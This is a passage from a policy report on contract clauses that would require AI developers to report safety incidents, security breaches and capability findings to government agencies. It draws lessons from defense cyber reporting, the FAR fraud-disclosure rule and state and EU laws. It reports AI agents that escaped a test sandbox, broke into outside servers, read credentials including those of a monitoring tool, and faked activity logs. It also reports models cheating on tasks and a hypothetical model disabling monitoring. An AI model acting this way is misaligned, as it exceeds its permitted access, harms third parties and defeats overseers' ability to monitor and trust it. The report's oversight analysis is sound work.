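GAO examined a sample of the mandatory reports and estimated that contractors filed 51% of them more than four days after discovering the incident and 20% of them more than 20 days after. It also estimated that in 55% of the reports the contractor did not know whether the attack had succeeded, and in 21% the contractor did not know whether the attack had affected covered defense information. Each estimate has a margin of error of up to eight percentage points.

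The missing information is easier to excuse than the delays. DC3 officials told GAO that it was unrealistic to expect a company to have all the required information within three days. Contractors in GAO's discussion groups agreed that only limited information was available by then, though they considered three days reasonable for an initial report. Few contractors supplied the missing information later, which is a more serious problem. GAO estimated that only 11% of the reports included a follow-up, and DC3 officials said that some companies did not respond to their questions.

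The officials added that they usually valued complete information over speed, except when an attack threatened a contractor's ability to support the military. A short first notice with a required follow-up would serve both speed and completeness better than a single form with a single deadline.

Contractors also used ambiguities in the clause to delay or avoid reporting. The clause does not define "discovery", and some companies started counting the 72 hours only after an internal review had confirmed the incident, which could take weeks. The SolarWinds attack, in which Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software, exposed a similar problem. Several defense companies found the code on their systems but did not report it because they had not seen it run or seen any data leave. The department could have replied that hidden Russian code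 is "potentially adverse" even if no one has seen it run.

DC3 could do little about late reports because it had no authority to enforce the deadline. Enforcement was the contracting officer's job, but the clause sends reports to DIBnet, so the officer may not know when a report arrived or when the company discovered the incident. An agency that wants AI developers to meet a deadline should make sure that whoever receives the reports can tell the contracting officer which ones are late.

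These figures cover only the reports that contractors filed. Nobody knows how many incidents they failed to report, so the overall record is probably worse.

The department's paperwork estimate does not fill this gap, because it measures the burden on companies rather than the number of incidents. According to PolicyRisk's *DoD Demands Cyber Incident Reports* (2026), which summarizes a Federal Register notice from that January, the department expects 1,971 respondents to submit about 16,223 responses a year. That total also covers paperwork about cloud services and requests to depart from security standards. DC3's mandatory reports averaged only about 240 a year in the period GAO studied.

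The estimate does help in judging complaints about cost. At 0.42 hours per response, the paperwork would take the average company about three and a half hours a year. That can hardly include the time needed to investigate a breach, but a competent company would do most of that investigation anyway.

GAO later marked its recommendation on contractor reporting as implemented, after the department began briefing contractors on why reporting matters and offering some of them free cybersecurity services. These steps may have helped, but GAO cited no new figures on late or incomplete reports when it explained its decision. It also did not mention a clearer definition of discovery or any new way to enforce the deadline.

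Progress in sharing reports has been more visible. GAO had found that the teams monitoring contractors' connections to the department's network did not pass incidents on to DC3. By 2024, DC3 was briefing Cyber Command and other agencies twice a week on contractors' reports.

### Checking whether contractors can detect attacks

A contractor that doesn't monitor its network will have little to report. The defense clause therefore also requires companies to follow NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard with 110 security requirements, some of which cover detecting and tracking incidents. The department gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply, then mostly took their word that they had.

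In a 2019 audit of contractor-owned networks, the department's inspector general found that this trust was misplaced. Contractors did not consistently follow the standard, and their weaknesses included poor tracking of cybersecurity incidents. The department's contracting offices had no process for checking compliance. Some contractors have since paid to settle False Claims Act allegations that they misrepresented their security.

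The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program in 2019 to verify contractors' claims about their cybersecurity. Its first phase, which began in November 2025, relies on self-assessments. Starting on November 10, 2026, the second phase would have required many contractors that handle sensitive information to get a certificate from an independent assessor.

The department suspended the second phase on July 13, 2026. In a memo, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to bring in more suppliers quickly, according to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). Davies blamed high costs and a shortage of assessors for driving small and innovative companies away from defense work. Experts interviewed in Host's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC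 Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026) confirmed the shortage, saying that the program needed thousands of assessors and had around 100.

Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued in the commentary *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. But more than half of the 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That is unsurprising, since the respondents included many companies that would have had to pay for certification.

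In late October the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes to the program, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported. The November date has passed, and contractors still appear to need only self-assessments, backed by a limited number of government inspections. The pause did not affect the duty to report incidents within 72 hours.

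The case against CMMC is much weaker for frontier developers. The government would not need thousands of assessors to inspect a handful of companies, and those companies can afford an inspection that might ruin a small machine shop. But the pause shows that the Pentagon will postpone verification if it fears losing suppliers. It has even fewer alternative suppliers for frontier AI than for machine parts, so developers could put it under similar pressure by threatening not to sell to it.

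### Which problems would recur with AI developers

Narrow definitions are the problem most likely to recur. Defense contractors looked for the reading of a clause that required the least from them, and AI developers have capable lawyers who would do the same. If a model tried to copy its own weights to an outside server and a security control stopped it, the developer could say that nothing happened, much as the companies that found the SolarWinds code did. An agency would still want to know about the attempt, especially if its own systems lack that control.

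Deciding when the reporting period starts would be even harder for a dangerous capability finding than for a breach. A breach has usually happened by the time a company begins to investigate it, but a capability finding may emerge over weeks as researchers repeat a test, improve their prompts and argue about what the results mean. If a developer could wait until its researchers all agreed, it might not have a reportable finding before the model went on sale.

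AI developers would miss incidents for different reasons. Frontier developers probably monitor their networks better than the shipping companies in the Senate inquiry did, but they also have to monitor what their models do across a huge number of conversations and automated tasks, where a harmful action may look like ordinary work. Developers also find only the capabilities they test for, and a duty to report bad results could discourage testing unless the contract also requires certain tests.

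There is limited evidence that fear kept defense contractors from reporting incidents. The Senate committee and GAO mostly describe confusion, narrow readings of the reporting duty, and missing information. Fear may still have played a part, since a company that fears the consequences of reporting has good reason to read its duty narrowly, but neither review shows how often that happened.

Fear of the consequences of reporting would probably matter more in AI than in defense contracting. A defense contractor hacked by China is the victim of a crime, whereas a developer whose model breaks into another company's network is reporting on its own product. Its customers may leave, and the GSA clause's suspension power and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show how quickly the government could leave too. A rule that a report alone does not prove bad security would help with breaches, but developers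 would want similar protection for reports about how their models behave.

Confusion about who should receive reports may be the easiest problem to prevent. In 2014 Senator James Inhofe, the committee's senior Republican, complained that companies had no clear mechanism for reporting intrusions, according to The Christian Science Monitor. DIBnet now gives defense contractors a single place to report. AI developers have no equivalent, and a developer that sells the same model to 30 agencies could have to report to 30 contracting officers with different forms and deadlines.

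A single portal would not solve the problem that Transportation Command had. Whoever received a report that a version of Gemini had begun ignoring users' instructions would need to know which agencies use that version, including those that use it through another company's product. Agencies would have to compile that list before the first report arrived and update it as vendors replaced their models.

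## Learning from the rule that contractors report their own violations

Under the defense cyber clause, companies mostly report what outsiders did to them. Since December 2008, the FAR has required many contractors to report their own wrongdoing, which is closer to the position of an AI developer whose model has caused harm. This mandatory disclosure rule covers fraud rather than dangerous AI, but it could strengthen a separate disclosure clause, because a developer that hid a reportable event while billing the government might then have to report the concealment.

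### Who must report, and what

The rule is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.203-13 Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct*. Under the same regulation's *3.1004 Contract clauses*, contracting officers must include this clause in contracts they expect to be worth more than $7.5 million and to last at least 120 days. The two acquisition councils that wrote the rule explained how it works in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2007-006, Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program* (2008). The expected value of all orders under a schedule contract of the kind OneGov uses counts toward the threshold, so even a small order can fall under a contract that contains the clause.

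A contractor must report when it has credible evidence that one of its principals, employees, agents or subcontractors broke certain laws in connection with the contract. These are the False Claims Act and the criminal laws on fraud, conflicts of interest, bribery and gratuities in Title 18 of the US Code. For example, a company would have to report a manager who paid a procurement official for inside information, or a team that knowingly billed for hours nobody worked.

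The company sends the report to the agency's inspector general, whose office investigates fraud, and a copy to the contracting officer. If the violation relates to a schedule order, the company must notify the inspectors general of both the agency that placed the order and the agency that runs the schedule.

The contractor must put the clause into subcontracts that exceed the same dollar threshold and last more than 120 days, and those subcontractors report directly to the government. Under the clause, any firm that supplies a prime contractor counts as a subcontractor. Unlike under the GSA clause, a developer selling through Carahsoft would therefore count as a subcontractor even if it never handled an agency's data. But it would have to report only if its subcontract was large and long enough.

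Standard payment clauses already require contractors to report and return overpayments of any size. The 2008 rule added a penalty for knowingly failing to disclose a "significant" overpayment. The councils let the official who decides on the penalty judge what counts as significant, and said that this depends on the circumstances as well as the amount.

The penalty for failing to report is suspension or debarment, which shuts a company out of new federal contracts. A company risks this if one of its principals knowingly fails to disclose credible evidence of a listed crime, a False Claims Act violation or a significant overpayment. The risk lasts until three years after the final payment on the contract, and it applies even if the contract was too small to contain the disclosure clause.

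A principal is an officer, director, owner, partner or senior manager. The councils wanted the term to be read broadly, so that it could include compliance officers and heads of internal audit. At an AI developer, the head of security would probably count as a principal, but a researcher who noticed a problem probably would not.

Most AI models reach the government as commercial products or services, and commercial vendors have lighter duties, as do small businesses.

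| Duty or risk | Large contractor, noncommercial work | Commercial vendor or small business |
|---|---|---|
| Have a written code of ethics | Yes | Yes |
| Report listed violations connected with this contract | Yes | Yes |
| Run ethics training and internal controls | Yes | No |
| Have a system for reporting violations on its other government contracts | Yes | No |
| Cooperate fully with investigators, as a term of the contract | Yes | No |
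| Risk debarment if a principal knowingly stays silent | Yes | Yes |

"Full cooperation" means giving investigators enough information to identify the offense and the people responsible, answering their requests for documents promptly, and letting them talk to employees. A company may still run its own investigation, defend itself and keep its lawyers' advice private, but the councils stressed that privilege never protects the underlying facts. If an AI clause borrowed this definition, a developer could withhold its lawyers' memo about an incident but not the model's logs. The drafter would also have to write the duty to cooperate into the clause, because the existing duty does not bind commercial vendors.

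### How sure a company must be, and how fast it must report

The councils first proposed requiring companies to report whenever they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone had committed a crime. Many commenters warned that companies would protect themselves by reporting every remote suspicion. On the Justice Department's advice, the councils switched to "credible evidence", a higher standard that gives a company time for a preliminary check. The company does not have to complete a complex investigation before reporting, and it may continue investigating afterward.

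The rule requires "timely" disclosure but sets no deadline. Commenters suggested 30, 60 or 90 days, but the councils decided that any number would be arbitrary and that they would struggle to define when the period began. The defense cyber clause suggests that the second concern was valid, because contractors found ways to delay the start of its 72-hour period. But omitting the deadline does not solve this problem. The councils said that a company cannot knowingly fail to disclose until it has determined that the evidence is credible, so the company still largely controls when its duty begins.

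That may be tolerable for fraud, since the government can recover money years later, but it would be much worse with a model still running on an agency's network.

### Why the government stopped relying on volunteers

For about two decades before the rule, the Defense Department invited contractors to report suspected fraud voluntarily. A contractor could make a preliminary disclosure and then take 60 days to investigate more fully. In return, it could hope for lower damages under the False Claims Act, a lighter criminal sentence and more favorable treatment if the government considered debarring it.

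In May 2007 the Justice Department asked for a rule requiring contractors to report their own violations, saying that few companies had accepted the invitation to do so voluntarily. Inspectors general agreed, and one reported that contractors had not disclosed the vast majority of the contractor crimes it investigated.

Of the 36 commenters who addressed mandatory disclosure in the first round, 17 opposed it. Some pointed out that the Justice Department had offered no data showing that the voluntary program had failed, and one noted that disclosures had stayed roughly level from 2005 to 2007. Others argued that a decline in disclosures could have innocent causes. For example, companies might have been committing fewer violations, or reporting them to contracting officers instead because inspectors general were slow.

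The councils replied that nobody disputed that few contractors used the program, and that prosecutors kept finding violations companies had not disclosed. This is a reasonable argument for a mandatory rule, but it does not show why companies had stayed silent or that a mandate would lead them to disclose.

The best evidence that a mandate could work came from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites and had already put a similar clause in its contracts. Its inspector general said contractors were reporting more wrongdoing and doing so earlier. But inspectors general wanted the power the new rule would give them, and some contractors described the office's experience less favorably. One commenter complained that the office had treated it as a federal matter when employees left work early but claimed to be present.

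Congress settled the question in June 2008 by passing the Close the Contractor Fraud Loophole Act, which required timely notice of crimes and overpayments. The Act also extended this duty to the commercial and overseas contracts that the councils had first planned to exempt. In its 2025 AI agreements, the Pentagon states an expectation that developers can help it avoid surprises. These agreements resemble the voluntary program more than the rule that replaced it.

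### What the disclosure counts show

The councils published no yearly totals for the voluntary program, so their record gives no firm baseline. They predicted that the new clause would produce 284 disclosures a year across the government. After a commenter objected to their estimate of three hours per disclosure, they raised it to 60 hours, which brought the total cost to about $1.7 million a year. They did not count internal investigations, which they thought an ethical company would conduct anyway. One commenter said these could cost between $1 million and $20 million each if a company hired outside lawyers.

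A later fact sheet from the Defense Department's inspector general, now called DoW OIG, lists 410 disclosures of fraud, conflicts of interest and bribery. If that is an annual figure, one department has been receiving more disclosures than the councils expected from the whole government. That would suggest the mandate increased disclosure, since few companies had used the voluntary program.

Even a reliably measured increase in disclosures would not show what share of violations companies disclose. The number of disclosures could rise because companies committed more fraud, sent inspectors general matters that contracting officers used to handle, or reported trivial errors to be safe. A company might also disclose only after learning that an employee was about to sue as a relator.

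There is little evidence on the quality of disclosures or how promptly companies make them. GAO could estimate how many cyber reports were late because the defense clause sets a deadline, but the mandatory disclosure rule has no comparable deadline. The councils predicted that companies would not flood inspectors general with trivial reports. A few hundred disclosures a year would be consistent with that prediction, though the total does not show how many were worth investigating.

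It is also hard to tell how often the government punishes contractors for failing to disclose violations. The fact sheet lists fewer than 200 suspensions and debarments but does not identify which, if any, were for this reason. The councils expected the question of punishment to arise only when the government had independently discovered a violation that a company knew about and ignored.

One commenter objected that a company that confesses will probably be punished for the original violation, while one that stays silent may escape punishment entirely. The councils answered that disclosure would still earn leniency even though it was now mandatory. Leniency helps, but a company that thinks the government will never find out can still expect to do better by staying silent. An AI developer hiding internal test results would often be in that position.

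### What the 2025 and 2026 FAR rewrite changes

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole FAR in April 2025, but the rewrite has left this rule mostly intact. The rule's policy is in Part 3, and the FAR Council announced new text for that part in *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025). The Department of Commerce (2025) told its contracting staff that the new text made minimal deletions and minor updates. Defense contracting officers have used the new text since February 1, 2026, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 3*.

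The 2008 text penalized a knowing failure "by a principal" to disclose. The new text, as quoted by the law firm Schwabe, penalizes a contractor for "knowingly failing to promptly disclose" and does not mention a principal. Read alone, the new wording could make a company answerable for what its junior staff knew. But the formal grounds for debarment are in Part 9 of the FAR, so a drafter should check whether that part still refers to principals before relying on the broader reading.

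In June 2026, OMB, the White House budget office, announced the first of three sets of proposed rules to make the rewrite permanent. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* said the proposal for Part 3 keeps the requirements for contractor codes of ethics and clarifies which clauses apply to commercial purchases and subcontracts. Comments were due by July 23. Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* noted that the proposals gave no date for final rules, though lawyers widely expected them to take effect in 2026.

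### Why a dangerous model is not a listed violation

The mandatory disclosure rule would probably not have required OpenAI or Anthropic to report that their models had broken into other companies' networks. The federal hacking law is in Title 18, and its official heading contains the word "fraud", so a lawyer might argue that the rule covers the break-ins. But the clause applies to violations by people and companies. It defines an agent as an "individual" with authority to act for the contractor, which an AI agent is not. The break-ins also happened during the developers' own testing, so they had no obvious connection with a government contract.

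The rule is even less likely to cover a dangerous capability finding, since a developer commits no fraud by learning that its model could help someone make a pathogen. It could apply if the developer lied about the finding to win a contract, because the fraud would then be connected with the award.

In 2008, an inspector general asked the councils to add safety issues to the rule. They declined because the subject was outside the scope of the rulemaking, and did not consider whether it was a good idea.

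The Defense Department's treatment of faulty parts is a better precedent for safety incidents. According to DoD OIG's archived web page *Contractor Disclosure Program*, contractors may report suspected counterfeit or substandard parts to the inspector general, but they must still meet their other reporting duties, including entries in a database that government and industry share. Reports need to help investigators find out who lied about a part and let other buyers check whether they have installed it. Agencies that use the same AI model would need a similar warning about incidents.

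### How hiding an incident could create a second duty to report

Suppose an agency's order requires a developer to report within 72 hours any attempt by its model to disable monitoring software. In March, the developer's engineers discover that the model did this on the agency's network. The head of security decides not to tell the agency, and the developer sends its usual invoices for April and May. In June, a new compliance officer finds emails about the incident.

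The company broke its contract when it missed the deadline, but a breach of contract is not by itself a violation listed in the mandatory disclosure rule. If the company knowingly submitted invoices while hiding a breach that mattered to the government's decision to pay, however, it may have violated the False Claims Act, which the rule does cover. Once the company has credible evidence of that violation, it must tell the inspector general. If the compliance officer or another principal knowingly fails to report it, the company risks debarment.

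This chain depends on a clear disclosure clause. The councils said officials may consider genuine disputes over the False Claims Act when judging whether a company knowingly failed to disclose. If the clause required reports only of "serious" model misbehavior, the developer could argue that it honestly thought the March incident was minor. That would give it a defense against both the False Claims Act allegation and the charge that it should have reported itself.

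Relying on invoices is another weakness. If an agency had paid 47 cents for Gemini before the incident, there might be no later invoice to challenge. Metered pricing creates regular invoices, but a reseller or cloud company may send them. A reseller that didn't know about the incident would not have knowingly billed falsely, so the government would have to show that the developer caused the false claim. The developer must also have accepted the disclosure clause.

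The second duty then requires the company to report that it hid something. The head of security, who has already decided to conceal the incident, has little reason to do so, so this duty is most useful when someone else learns what happened. An inspector general told the councils that a mandatory rule gives honest employees leverage over colleagues who want to protect the company. The compliance officer in this example could argue that silence would now put all of the company's federal business at risk, not just one order.

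Even if the chain works, the information may arrive too late to prevent harm. For example, the agency might learn in June that a model tampered with its monitoring in March. The report would also go to an office that specializes in fraud. DoD OIG's *Contractor Disclosure Program* (2025), a brochure for contractors, describes a process in which the office confirms receipt, may investigate, and coordinates remedies with the Justice Department. The contracting officer's copy might lead someone to restrict the model sooner, but only if that officer recognized the danger and knew whom to call.

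The Pentagon's direct agreements with developers are other transaction agreements, so they may lack the mandatory disclosure clause. The department would need to negotiate a duty to report concealment along with the duty to report incidents. It could also require a senior executive to confirm in writing, before each payment, that the developer has reported every covered event. Fraud would be easier to prove from a knowingly false confirmation than from silence, and the executive would have a personal reason to ask the engineers what they had found.

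## Defining what must be reported, by whom and when

The government can punish a developer for hiding an event only if the contract clearly required the developer to report it. A definition of reportable events can leave out some that matter. For example, California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but in August 2026 a state official said that the law had not covered an attack by OpenAI's models on another company.

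OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its researchers switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to get the answers to the test.

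An OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

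Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced its models' role five days later. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the California governor's emergency services office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

### Reporting laws in California, New York and Europe

The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

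- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

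The first three all require actual harm. If a foreign government copied the weights of an unreleased Claude model, Anthropic would not have to tell California unless someone got hurt.

Arnold and Llerena considered whether the fourth part covered the Hugging Face attack. The models may have deceived OpenAI, and the company had designed its test to measure hacking skills, not to elicit an attack on a real business. But the attack did limited financial damage and injured nobody, so it would be hard to show that it revealed a higher risk of catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that they deceived OpenAI but does little to show a higher risk of catastrophe.

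A developer might need a full investigation to know whether all these conditions hold. As Arnold and Llerena point out, reports are meant to produce that information, so it makes little sense to require it before anyone files.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident but allows only 72 hours. According to PolicyRisk, that period begins when a developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so a developer cannot wait until it is certain.

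Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the reporting system and write rules. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office will also enforce parts of the law against large developers, alongside the state attorney general. The office can demand follow-up reports, which would make New York's reports more useful, but its rules are unlikely to help with an event outside the statute's definition.

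The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

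These European duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. The Next Web points out that they may not cover the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI attributes most of it to an internal research model. The AI Office could reply that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, if that model was on the European market at the time.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
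|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force, but the code is voluntary |
| What counts | Death, injury or catastrophe, plus some deception of the developer | Same as California | Serious harm; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Start of the clock | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement |
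| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Follow-up report | Optional | If the new office requires it | Required under the code |
| Unreleased models | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |

### What a federal contract term would add

Reports required by state law go to state officials. California may pass them to the federal government but does not have to, whereas a contract term could require the developer to report directly to the federal agency that depends on the model. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If a model contributed to a disaster during a lawful military operation, its developer might argue that this exclusion freed it from reporting.

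California does receive some information about capabilities. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the emergency services office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. A federal clause could require a copy of each summary with almost no extra work for the developer. But a summary can be vague, and the developer largely decides what to assess.

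Securities law separately requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This applies to Google's parent company and, since it went public in November, to Anthropic (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). An agency needs different information than an investor does. The theft of a few hundred messages about model security might not affect a large company's share price, but it could help an intruder attack the agency's copy of the model.

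The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand documents from developers. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that it has done so with both companies. A subpoena can produce far more detail than a contractor's report, but the FTC has to know there is something to ask about. The subpoenas also came months after the incidents, which would be too late for an agency deciding whether to keep a model on its network.

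Federal preemption could remove some of the state duties. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025, according to the National Law Review, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Mission Local reported in September 2026 that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, though Congress could pass one that overrides the states. A drafter who wants to use a state definition should therefore copy it into the contract instead of citing the statute.

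A federal clause could also reduce duplicate paperwork. SB 53 lets California's emergency services office accept compliance with a federal "law, regulation, or guidance document" if its reporting standards are at least as strict, and New York's office will have a similar power. A clause in the acquisition regulations might qualify, but a term in one negotiated agreement probably would not. If a developer chose this option in California, failing to meet the federal standard would violate state law.

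### Choices for safety incidents

A harm threshold filters out trivial events, but SB 53's is so high that the government would usually learn about a qualifying incident from the news. A federal clause could set a lower threshold, such as a serious injury or $1 million in damage. It could also require developers to report certain behavior, such as a model entering a network without permission, even if no harm follows. Investigators can check computer logs for such access without first deciding whether the model "deceived" anyone or its developer "lost control".

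Near misses are harder to handle because there are so many. METR found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt required a report within three days, officials would soon stop reading the reports. A drafter could require only a quarterly summary of attempts that stay inside a test environment. Developers would still have to promptly report any attempt to disable monitoring or copy the model's weights, even if a safeguard stopped it, unless it happened in a test designed to elicit that behavior.

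The clause must also specify how sure the developer has to be before the duty to report begins. Requiring actual knowledge rewards a slow investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the Hugging Face attack only when it contacted Hugging Face to have credentials revoked and was told they already had been. Under an actual-knowledge standard, OpenAI could say its duty began with that conversation, whereas under a reasonable-belief standard it would probably have begun during the internal investigation that led to it.

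Whose belief triggers the duty to report is equally important. An internal team and on-call staff saw the warnings in May and June. If only an executive's knowledge counted, those warnings would not have triggered a report. A clause could instead count the knowledge of anyone responsible for security, safety or testing. Some of them will raise false alarms, so the developer should be able to withdraw a report that turns out to be wrong.

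A developer may also discover an incident months after it happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's announcement, the company reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The earliest incident dated from April. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began its review on July 23, had identified all three incidents by July 24 and told the affected organizations on July 27.

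That schedule suggests that a developer can produce a first report within 72 hours. But a deadline that starts at discovery does not require developers to look for incidents, and Anthropic did not look until a competitor's announcement prompted it to. A contract could require developers to review their test logs at regular intervals.

In one incident that Anthropic reported, a model put a software package in PyPI, a public registry, and 15 systems retrieved it in the ordinary course of their work, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. One belonged to a security company whose scanner ran the code, which then sent out the company's credentials. The model never entered the victims' systems directly, so a clause that covered only models "accessing" other people's computers might miss the incident. The clause should also cover models that cause their code to run on those computers.

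An outside tester sometimes sees an incident before the developer does. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A developer should have to report incidents its testers tell it about, with the deadline counted from when it hears of them. It can require prompt notice in its agreements with testing companies, though a government institute may not accept such a term.

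The reporting requirement must cover incidents involving unreleased models. One such model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and another was involved in Anthropic's incidents. Arnold and Llerena write that developers' internal models are often more capable than their public ones and may run with fewer safeguards.

Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first, when a fuller one would interfere with fixing the problem, and a thorough account later. SB 53 requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The longer account should explain what instructions the model had, which safeguards were off, how the company noticed the incident, how long it took to respond and whether there had been earlier warnings. It also needs a deadline, since defense contractors rarely followed up on their cyber incident reports.

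### Choices for security breaches

For security breaches, the most important choice is which assets the reporting requirement covers. Developers should have to report the theft of model weights even if no one has misused them, because an agency cannot take precautions against misuse if it does not know about the theft. The requirement should include the weights of unreleased models, which may be the ones an intelligence service wants most. A clause could also cover research secrets, customer data and information about how the developer secures its models.

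The clause should cover more than computer intrusions, because a listening device can pick up a model's design without anyone breaking into a server. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

Large companies constantly face failed break-ins, and reporting each one would be pointless. A quarterly count would be enough for most. But companies should individually report any attempt that gets past some of the defenses around the model weights before another stops it, because the next attacker might get past them all. For successful breaches, the reporting period should start when the company reasonably believes that someone got in, even if it does not yet know what they took.

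### Why capability findings are the hardest to define

A reporting deadline is hard to set for a capability finding because no event clearly marks when the deadline should start. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August that its coming Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI also said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. A contract clause could set the deadline to run from when a test first revealed that ability or from when OpenAI accepted the result.

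Test results also depend on how hard the tester tried. A model that fails to break into a server in 10 attempts may succeed in 1,000, or when researchers give it better tools and turn off its safeguards. A developer's report that it found no dangerous capability therefore means little unless it explains what the developer tried.

The duty to report can also discourage testing. Suppose two developers train equally dangerous models. One spends a month testing whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, finds that it could, and has to tell the government. The other runs a few quick tests and finds nothing. If the government responds by restricting the first model, it punishes the more careful developer, which may test less next time.

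Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum testing requirements to remove this advantage. The contract would list the tests, how many attempts each needs, and whether to run them with safeguards off. The list would have to change as models improve, so the government would need a way to update it without renegotiating the whole contract. A developer could still run the tests badly on purpose, for example by assigning inexperienced staff, but that would be harder to excuse than not testing.

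A fixed schedule also helps, because developers that must report their results every three months, even if they found nothing, can't avoid a report by running fewer tests. METR has argued that periodic reporting also avoids the incentive to rush assessments just before a model's release. But a dangerous result could go unreported for almost three months, so the most serious findings still need a separate deadline.

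A clause could rely on the thresholds developers set for themselves, such as OpenAI's "critical" level. The developer's staff already know them, and the government would not have to write its own. But a company that writes the threshold can also interpret it. Fortune (2026) reported that in February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute involved ambiguous wording in OpenAI's own safety framework, and OpenAI says it complied. If a contract uses a company's thresholds, it should specify the version in force at signing, so that later edits cannot weaken the duty to report.

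A more practical trigger may be what the developer does about a result. OpenAI paused work on Astra and said on September 1 that it would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Someone made each decision on a particular day. A duty to report such decisions would also have covered Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. But a careless developer that sees an alarming result and does nothing would owe no report, so this trigger has to supplement the required tests.

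Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for finding a problem. Such reports could help the government follow trends, but an agency couldn't use them to find out whether its own model is the dangerous one. There are also so few frontier developers that officials could often guess which company a report described.

### Illustrative wording

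The following is sample wording and is not ready to sign. "Developer" means the company that trained the model, even if another company sold it to the government.

> (a) *Safety incidents.* The Developer shall report any event in which one of its models (1) enters, or causes code to run on, a system or network without permission; (2) tries to disable monitoring or copy its own weights, except in a test designed to elicit that behavior; or (3) contributes materially to a death, a serious injury or more than $1 million in damage.
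>
> (b) *Security breaches.* The Developer shall report unauthorized access, by any means, to (1) model weights; (2) nonpublic information about how it builds, tests or secures its models; or (3) customer data or account records. Access by a security tester counts if the tester reaches live information of these kinds.
>
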